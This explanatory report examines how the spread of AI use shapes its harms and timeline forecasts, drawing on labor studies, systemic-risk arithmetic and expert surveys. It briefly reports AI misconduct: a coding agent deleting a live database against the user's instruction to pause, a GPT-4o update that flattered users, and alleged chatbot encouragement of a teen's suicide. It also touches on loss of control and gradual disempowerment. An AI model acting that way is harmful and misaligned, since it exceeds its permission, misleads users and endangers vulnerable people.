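Payroll records are better evidence than a national trend because they let researchers compare workers in different occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

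In August 2026 the three economists extended the data to June. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or control for exposure to higher interest rates.

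The same study found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy, and it describes its results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that the results have also become more sensitive to the choice of model when the researchers control for each firm's overall hiring. That weakens the 2025 finding, which relied on such a control to rule out that young people simply worked for struggling firms.

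Evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations that AI can easily assist or perform. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

Other studies find no effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, also found no clear link between AI use and employment in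 October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a shop isn't unemployed but still counts toward the gap in exposed occupations. Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that young people have fewer openings in exposed occupations and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

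Exposure is also a crude way to group jobs. The Daily Herald reports that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Without medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers are growing with the health care industry, employment in the group fell by 1.6 percent. Growing demand for a product or service can outweigh AI's effect on the number of workers needed to provide it.

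Job losses depend more on how much time AI saves each worker than on how many workers use it, because a manager can leave a post unfilled only if the team saves enough time. If AI saves each person on a team of ten 2 percent of their time, the team still needs all ten. At 10 percent, nine people can do the work of ten, and the next person to leave may not be replaced. Job losses could therefore grow faster than hours of use once many teams pass that point. Current models can already produce some of these savings, but much larger job losses would probably require models that do whole jobs reliably.

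### One flaw in many places

Breadth of use matters most when many users depend on the same model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this monoculture. When one or a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in one of them can appear almost everywhere at once. A developer might find the flaw by testing the model before release, but cannot learn from those tests how many hospitals or banks will rely on the model.

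Suppose 100 banks use AI to assess loans, and each bank's system has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average five banks fail each year, whether or not they use the same model. What changes is the variance in the number of failures, $X$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

Here $n$ is the number of banks, $p$ is each bank's chance of failure, and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures at any two banks. If the failures are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the chance that 20 or more banks fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the banks use one model and always fail together, $\rho$ is 1. Then no bank fails in 95 percent of years, and all 100 fail in the other 5 percent, which might bring down a financial system that can cope with five failures.

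A shared flaw can also do more harm to an individual. If ten employers use different screening tools, each with an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same tool, that chance is one in five.

Current models are capable enough to cause this kind of failure. Better models might have fewer flaws, but they would also lead more institutions to rely on them. Surveys of AI adoption don't measure the danger well, because 100 firms spread across 20 suppliers count the same as 100 firms that share one.

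### Agents that set each other off

Failures can also spread from one system to another. Goemans and colleagues give the example of financial markets, where AI agents that respond to one another could turn a small error into a large one. If each failure causes $R$ further failures on average, and $R$ is less than 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With $R$ at 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and at 1 or above the failures can keep spreading until they run out of connected systems. Adding connections can therefore have little effect for a long time, but once $R$ is close to 1, even a modest increase can have a very large effect.

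Regulators found that on May 6, 2010, long before current AI, an automated program selling a large number of American stock futures helped set off a chain of trades by other firms' algorithms. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and most of the fall reversed within about twenty minutes. Prices in the futures market began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

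Cascades depend on how much authority agents are given, as well as on how many are connected. An agent that drafts an order for a person to approve can't set off another agent until the person agrees. Requiring approval lowers $R$, but it also removes much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

When an agent has broad permissions, a serious accident can happen with only one user. Qiao and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had told it to pause changes to the code. The platform then separated customers' development databases from their live ones. A more capable agent might have followed the instruction, but the separation protects customers even when an agent ignores instructions.

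### AI companions

The harm from AI companions depends on how many people use them and how much time each person spends with them. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so the survey can't show that chatbots made them lonely. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

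A trial gives slightly better evidence on depth of use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so this result is also only a correlation.

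Even a rare problem affects many people when a product is popular enough. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them may have been in distress before they opened the app, and some may have received good advice. But OpenAI's decisions about how the model responds to them now matter as much as the policies of a large health service.

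Some families say those decisions have led to deaths. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility. The alleged harm did not require a frontier advance. The model involved had been public for almost a year, and the parents object mostly to how it responded to a vulnerable person over a long period.

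### The strike on Minab

Military targeting AI is dangerous even though very few people use it, because each decision can kill. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

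AI's part in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

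A human can make the final decision without having time to make it well. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking each target properly took half an hour, checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. A large military could easily provide that many people, but the public doesn't know how many checked the targets or how long they spent on each.

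If the cause was an old record that listed the school as a military site, a better model might not have helped unless somebody had asked it to check for outdated records. The risk depends mainly on how much authority commanders give the system, both formally and in practice, and on how fast they expect it to work. No survey of AI use would have revealed this risk.

### When institutions stop needing people

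Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies by delegating more and more to AI, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence these institutions by striking, quitting, protesting or refusing to serve.

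If AI becomes cheaper and better than people in most of these roles, companies and governments that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't, and ordinary people will have less leverage. The paper compares this to countries that live off oil, whose rulers depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers. People's loss of influence in one system can also worsen it in another. For example, owners of automated companies could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect everyone else. Each step might look reasonable to those taking it, but the result could be impossible to undo.

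The main objection is that people would see their loss of influence coming and could use AI to prevent it. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, citizens could ask them which policies threaten their influence and how to organize against them. People would still have votes and property, and retired people in democracies already have a great deal of political influence without working.

The objection is strong against the idea that people would lose control without noticing, but weaker against the argument about competition. A company that learns from its AI adviser that automation will eventually weaken everyone's bargaining power may still automate, because otherwise its rivals will do so first. Good advice could help companies and countries negotiate, but it doesn't solve a problem that requires thousands of companies or dozens of countries to act together. Retired people's influence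 also depends on fair elections. A government could stop holding them, though today it would still need officials and soldiers willing to obey.

Gradual disempowerment would require many institutions at once to use AI heavily and delegate authority to it, and the AI would have to be far more capable and reliable than today's. Workers still use generative AI in only a small share of their hours, so the process has hardly begun by the paper's own standard. How fast it would move after a large advance in capability is much less certain, because its speed would depend on the same diffusion lag as other economic effects.

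### Do broad harms give ample warning?

Harms that depend on wide use should develop in public over years, which would give governments time to respond. Qiao and colleagues accept a version of this argument for effects that build up over time, as in employment and education. They think there is more time to intervene in these cases, and they recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment.

The evidence on jobs partly supports them. Researchers first documented the gap for young workers in August 2025, when employment across the economy was still healthy. More than a year later, they still can't say how much of it AI caused. Governments have had plenty of time to respond, but this uncertainty makes expensive policies hard to justify.

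Shared models can fail without warning. In the example of the 100 banks, a shared model would appear safe in 19 years out of 20, so a good safety record would be weak evidence against a future failure.

Breadth of use can also jump overnight, as it did for reasoning models among ChatGPT's free users when GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. An update can spread a flaw just as quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company's standard tests missed the problem, and the update reached a product with hundreds of millions of users. No adoption survey would have detected it, because the number of ChatGPT users had barely changed.

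OpenAI began withdrawing that update three days later. Central control also has an advantage, because a company can usually send a fix to everyone as quickly as it sent the flaw.

People's dependence on AI is harder to reverse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Skills can fade as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the drop. But if the effect is real, doctors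 at a clinic that switched off a faulty tool would find fewer growths than if they had never used it.

Hiring fewer young people could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level workers was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Searching for information, writing first drafts and making spreadsheets are also how beginners develop judgment, according to the article on Huxiu. A firm that stops training juniors in 2026 may not run short of experienced staff until the mid-2030s, and it would then need years to train more.

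A warning is also useful only if somebody collects it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harms that occur after a model's release, because even well-designed safety policies can't prevent all of them. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the rest, a hospital that discovered a dangerous flaw in a widely used model might have no established way to tell other hospitals that depend on it.

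## What does adding diffusion do to AI timelines?

To predict when a harm that depends on wide use will occur, a forecaster has to estimate when the capability will exist and how long people will then take to adopt it widely enough. A diffusion-weighted forecast adds that adoption time to the capability date, which delays the predicted date by decades for some harms and barely changes it for others.

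### Adding a lag to a capability date

The forecaster starts with a probability distribution for $C$, the date when the capability first exists. The next step is to decide what level of use the harm requires, which might be half of all firms, a tenth of working hours or a single attacker. The forecaster then estimates a distribution for $L$, the lag between the capability and that level of use. The conditions for the harm are in place at

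$$H = C + L$$

The harm itself may come later than $H$, or never.

Suppose a capability arrives in 2028 and 10 percent of firms use it by 2030. If adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve and takes 20 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, half of firms will use it by 2040. If the rise takes 8 years, half will use it by 2034.

| Share of firms using the capability | 20 years from 10% to 90% | 8 years from 10% to 90% |
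|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| 25% | 2035 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2034 |
| 75% | 2045 | 2036 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2038 |

The share of firms that must adopt AI before a harm is possible can affect its timing as much as the speed of adoption. A harm that requires a quarter of firms to adopt AI becomes possible in 2035 if adoption is slow, while one that requires half of firms becomes possible in 2034 if adoption is fast.

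The table assumes that every firm will eventually use the capability. If only 40 percent ever have a use for it, adoption will never reach half of firms, so a realistic distribution for $L$ should give that outcome some probability. The table also assumes that firms adopt the capability from scratch, but many already pay for AI products, and suppliers can add new abilities to them. If a quarter of firms started using the capability that way as soon as it arrived in 2028, even the slow curve would reach half of firms by 2033. Adding features to existing products does much less to speed up deep use, because a firm can have a new feature for years without changing its work.

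The date the capability arrives is also uncertain. Suppose it has a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2028, a 50 percent chance in 2030 and a 25 percent chance in 2036. In the example above, the lag until half of firms adopt it is 6 years with fast adoption and 12 years with slow adoption. Suppose also that fast adoption has a 60 percent chance and slow adoption has a 40 percent chance. If the date and the lag are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of their probabilities.

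| Capability arrives | Half of firms use it, fast adoption | Half of firms use it, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2034 (15%) | 2040 (10%) |
| 2030 | 2036 (30%) | 2042 (20%) |
| 2036 | 2042 (15%) | 2048 (10%) |

The median date for diffusion is 2040, although the median date for the capability is 2030 and the median lag is 6 years. The sum of those medians is 2036, but the combinations that give 2036 or earlier have a total probability of only 45 percent. Medians, unlike averages, often can't be added, so adding a typical adoption time to a published median for a capability may give a date that is wrong by several years.

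Independence is also doubtful. Fast progress brings the capability sooner, and it soon brings better successors, which firms may adopt faster and which can do more of the work of installing themselves. Early dates would then tend to go with short lags. Suppose the chance of fast adoption is 90 percent if the capability arrives in 2028, 60 percent if it arrives in 2030 and 30 percent if it arrives in 2036. The average date for half of firms is the same as before, about 2039. But the chance of reaching that level by 2034 rises from 15 to 22.5 percent, and the chance of waiting until 2048 rises from 10 to 17.5 percent. The general rule is

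$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(L) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C, L)$$

In this example, the correlation raises the standard deviation from 4.2 years to 5.0. A forecaster who ignores it will underestimate the chances of both a very fast and a very slow transformation. But if the capability arrives late, firms that have practiced for years on weaker models might adopt it quickly. The correlation would then be negative, and the forecast would be narrower.

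### Lags of zero, one and ten years

The same three possible capability dates can be applied to three harms with different diffusion lags. The first harm, a developer losing control of a model it uses internally, has no lag. The second is a wave of attacks by criminals, who need about a year to get a comparable model and build an operation around it. The third arises only when AI is used deeply across the economy, ten years after the capability exists.

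| Harm | Lag | Median date at which it becomes possible | Chance that it is possible by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a developer | 0 years | 2030 | 75% |
| Criminal attacks | 1 year | 2031 | 75% |
| Harm from deep, economy-wide use | 10 years | 2040 | 0% |

Adding diffusion doesn't change the first date, but it delays the second by one year and the third by ten. The one-year delay is small compared with the eight-year spread in capability dates. If each lag turned out to be twice as long as expected, the second date would move by another year and the third by another ten, while the first would stay the same.

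Better data on adoption would therefore greatly improve forecasts of the third harm but hardly improve the other two, because nearly all of their uncertainty comes from the capability date. Applying one general lag to all AI risk would be a serious mistake. A planner who added ten years to all three dates would conclude that there was no chance of losing control of a model by 2032, although the example gives a 75 percent chance that this will be possible by then.

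### Two medians 69 years apart

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors, the median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, the researchers expected a diffusion lag of 69 years. People still cite the survey as recent because its results were not published in a journal until October 2025.

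That reading is probably wrong, because Grace and co-authors told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. They asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones mainly shows how much the answers depend on wording. Respondents to the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and retail salesperson, which may have made full automation seem more distant.

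Other results support this explanation. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Beliefs about how institutions adopt technology are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 isn't a sound estimate of the diffusion lag.

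### Expert panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute defined its target more precisely in a more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

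The target requires a product to be on sale at a tolerable price, so an unreleased model wouldn't count, but it doesn't require anyone to have adopted the product. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

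The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The date with an overall chance of one half is then about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if they came from one person, so it's only approximate.)

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effects on society would be by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 (a technology of the century, like electricity), 24 percent to level 9 (which includes agriculture), and 11 percent to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). That adds up to a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, compared with only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by then.

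So these experts expect very large effects before AGI, from weaker systems that people use widely. Adding a diffusion lag to their AGI date would place the first major effects decades later than the experts expect. A diffusion-weighted forecast has to start from the capability that the particular effect requires, which for many economic effects is much less than AGI.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a weaker capability. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70 percent. If the trend continues, by 2030 frontier models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time, at a quality the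 researchers call minimally sufficient.

Mertens and colleagues also found that AI improved gradually across many tasks, rather than jumping from useless to excellent on a few, so $C$ is less like a single date. Firms can adopt AI for the easiest tasks years before it can do the hardest ones, so part of the diffusion happens before the capability is complete.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a capability that matters mostly inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three forecasters assume that only technical limits slow development.

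| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AI replaces the programmers at one company, if the company chooses | Late 2027 to early 2030 |
| Mertens and colleagues | AI does most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI on sale outperforms leading professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens this century |
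| Grace and co-authors | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |

None of these four forecasts includes the time society takes to adopt the technology, so diffusion can't explain why their dates differ. They differ partly because the forecasts require AI to do different amounts and partly because the forecasters disagree about progress. By November, for example, the AI Futures Project thought AI able to automate all white-collar work might well exist before 2028. The expert panel expected AI to reach a similar target far later, although its members answered six months before METR measured faster progress at Anthropic.

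### Economists who expect rapid progress and ordinary growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of its economic effects. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, then forecast the American economy both unconditionally and under each scenario.

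In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. Respondents were also reminded that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or integration difficulties could delay their use.

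Economists gave an average probability of 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. Even in the rapid scenario, it was only 3.3 percent for the first period and 3.5 percent for the second, while AI experts forecast 5.3 percent for the second period. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if progress was rapid. They attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

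The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes the economists' reasons. Some pointed to the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity. Others cited an aging population, trade conflict, or the time it takes to build power plants and data centers.

A diffusion lag can't fully explain these numbers. A lag delays growth but doesn't reduce the total, and in the rapid scenario firms would have two decades to adopt AI before 2050. In the earlier example, even slow adoption reached 90 percent of firms 22 years after the capability arrived. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s must think that adoption will take even longer, that the fastest growth will already be over, or that the eventual gain will be modest because some work will remain slow or scarce. The growth questions covered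 only the two five-year periods, so the answers wouldn't show a boom in the 2030s.

The size of the eventual gain therefore needs its own estimate. If AI raises output by 25 percent once everyone has adopted it, a shorter lag brings that gain sooner but doesn't make it larger. The economists' forecasts imply a gain of about this size. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050, at \$54.7 trillion compared with \$43.7 trillion.

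Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This is good evidence that progress on benchmarks alone won't settle arguments about growth or jobs.

The result may not generalize well, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The participating economists were younger and had published less in leading journals than those invited, though weighting the answers for experience and region changed the results little. The survey ended before most of 2026's advances, so its 14 percent estimate for rapid progress may be out of date. The growth forecasts within that scenario should have aged better, because they already assume very capable AI.

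Published economic models vary even more than the survey answers. According to Karger and colleagues, one analysis based on the Wharton budget model projects that AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. Economists at the OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it, which compounds to between 4 and 14 percent. Daron Acemoglu estimates a gain in total factor productivity of only about 0.07 points a year, because he expects most tasks that AI can currently affect to be low in value or too hard to automate reliably.

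### Investment and adoption in one model

Adding a diffusion lag to the date a capability arrives treats the capability's development as independent of the economy. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) represents AI development and the economy in a single system. Epoch released it in 2025 as an interactive tool with adjustable assumptions.

In GATE, investors decide how much of the economy's output to spend on computing power and AI research. More computing power and better software let AI automate a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The capability date is therefore a result of the model and depends on how profitable investors expect AI to be.

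Adjustment costs are the main brake on investment. Building many data centers and chip factories at once costs more per unit than building them gradually. In a standard textbook version, investing an amount $I$ when the existing stock of capital is $K$ brings an extra cost of

$$\frac{\phi}{2}\,\frac{I^2}{K}$$

where $\phi$ measures how disruptive rapid expansion is. Doubling the rate of investment quadruples this cost, so investors spread construction over more years.

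GATE models adoption in much less detail. In the basic model, automation depends on whether AI can do a task and whether there is enough computing power to run it. The model does not directly represent delays such as a hospital needing three years to get approval, retrain staff and rewrite its procedures. GATE is therefore useful for studying how soon economic transformation could happen if chips and money were the main limits, but its dates will be too early if the main limit is how quickly organizations can adopt AI.

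The model also gives a reason to expect $C$ and $L$ to be correlated. Heavy investment brings the capability sooner and pays for the chips that customers need to use it. A forecaster could combine the two approaches by taking the capability date from a model like GATE and adding a separate distribution for the time that approval and reorganization take. The lag should then exclude any wait for computing power, since GATE already includes that.

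### Working backward from coding speed

Some forecasters use adoption data in the opposite direction, to estimate when a capability will arrive. The AI Futures Project used to base its date for an Automated Coder on METR's time horizons, but it was hard to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one in April because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If one new model can change the required horizon by a factor of three, measuring current horizons precisely is of limited use in forecasting the date.

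In August the group added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and on those companies' revenue. The first method starts from the present speedup $u_0$, where 2 means that programmers work twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues assume that the gain, $u-1$, doubles every $d$ months. The time until the speedup reaches the level $u_{AC}$ that marks an Automated Coder is then

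$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speedup of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Other plausible inputs give other dates:

| Present speedup | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
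|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

The lowest speedup in the table is the top of a range that METR measured. METR considered that range too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in the study. The highest speedup comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. These estimates differ greatly, but the dates they imply are less than two years apart because the gain grows exponentially.

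The doubling time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported a 1.25x speedup in September 2025 and a 4x speedup about seven months later. The gain over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

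They argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't matter much unless it was growing. That holds if people always overstate the gain by the same proportion, since the proportion cancels out. But the first figure is a median from people selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from an internal survey. Some of the twelvefold rise could come from that difference.

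### What revenue can reveal

For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve to the leading AI developer's revenue and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. The group then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and read off the corresponding capability score and date.

If that revenue were ten times today's, a company growing tenfold a year would reach it in 12 months. A company growing fivefold a year, the low end of the group's central estimates of current growth, would take 17 months. If the threshold were a hundred times today's revenue, the wait would be 24 months at the faster rate and 34 at the slower. The timeline therefore depends heavily on a guess about the threshold, which can't yet be checked because no company has reached the milestone. This is one reason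 the group gives more weight to coding speedup.

Revenue does have an advantage over benchmarks, because customers pay for results. A model that does well on tests but makes too many mistakes at work will lose business. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the revenue of Claude Code, which had passed \$2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. That is strong evidence that programmers found it useful, and more direct evidence than any benchmark score could have provided.

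Revenue is weaker evidence of how capable the model was. It is the number of customers, multiplied by how much each one uses and by the price per unit. If the number of customers grows fourfold and each uses two and a half times as much at the same price, revenue grows tenfold, even if the model stays the same. Falling prices reduce the revenue from the same amount of use. The 41 percent drop in the average price of tokens between March and September meant that businesses could use about 70 percent more AI for the same money.

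Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further objections. Competition between similar models could hold revenue down no matter how capable the models became. Revenue could also rise for reasons unrelated to lasting usefulness, such as trial projects by large companies or deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its curve doesn't account for profit margins or the share of computing power that developers use to serve customers. The second omission is a particular problem for risk forecasts, because a developer that believed it was close to automating AI research might move chips from paying customers to its own researchers. Its revenue growth would then slow while its capabilities were improving fastest, and the revenue method would give a later date when it should give an earlier one. Revenue also doesn't reflect models that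 a developer has built but not sold.

The revenue method forecasts a capability, but it depends on an assumption about diffusion. It works best when the delay between a better model and higher sales stays the same, because a constant delay shifts the whole curve and the fit accounts for that. If customers start to adopt new models faster, revenue will rise faster than capability and the forecast date will be too early. If regulation or caution slows adoption, the date will be too late.

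All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. He estimated the inputs before calculating the results, but his general sense of the pace of progress could still have influenced all the inputs. Forecasters differed much more than the methods did. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would arrive after April 2030.

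Coding speedup is a safer source for $C$ than revenue in a diffusion-weighted forecast, because it occurs inside the developer and doesn't depend on how quickly customers buy. Using revenue would count slow adoption twice, once in the capability date and again in the lag.

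## Have forecasters been better at predicting capability or its effects?

Over a single year, forecasters have predicted benchmark scores fairly well and real-world effects less well. They underestimated some effects, such as AI companies' revenue, and overestimated others, such as public concern. However, the biggest miss of 2026 was about capability. Both sides of the debate had expected that AI would still not be independently discovering new science in early 2029, but it solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026.

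### Forecasts for 2025

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to compare the median answer to each question with the outcome. Respondents could also give a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the outcome. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80 percent of those ranges should have contained it.

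| Question | Value given or known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
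| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

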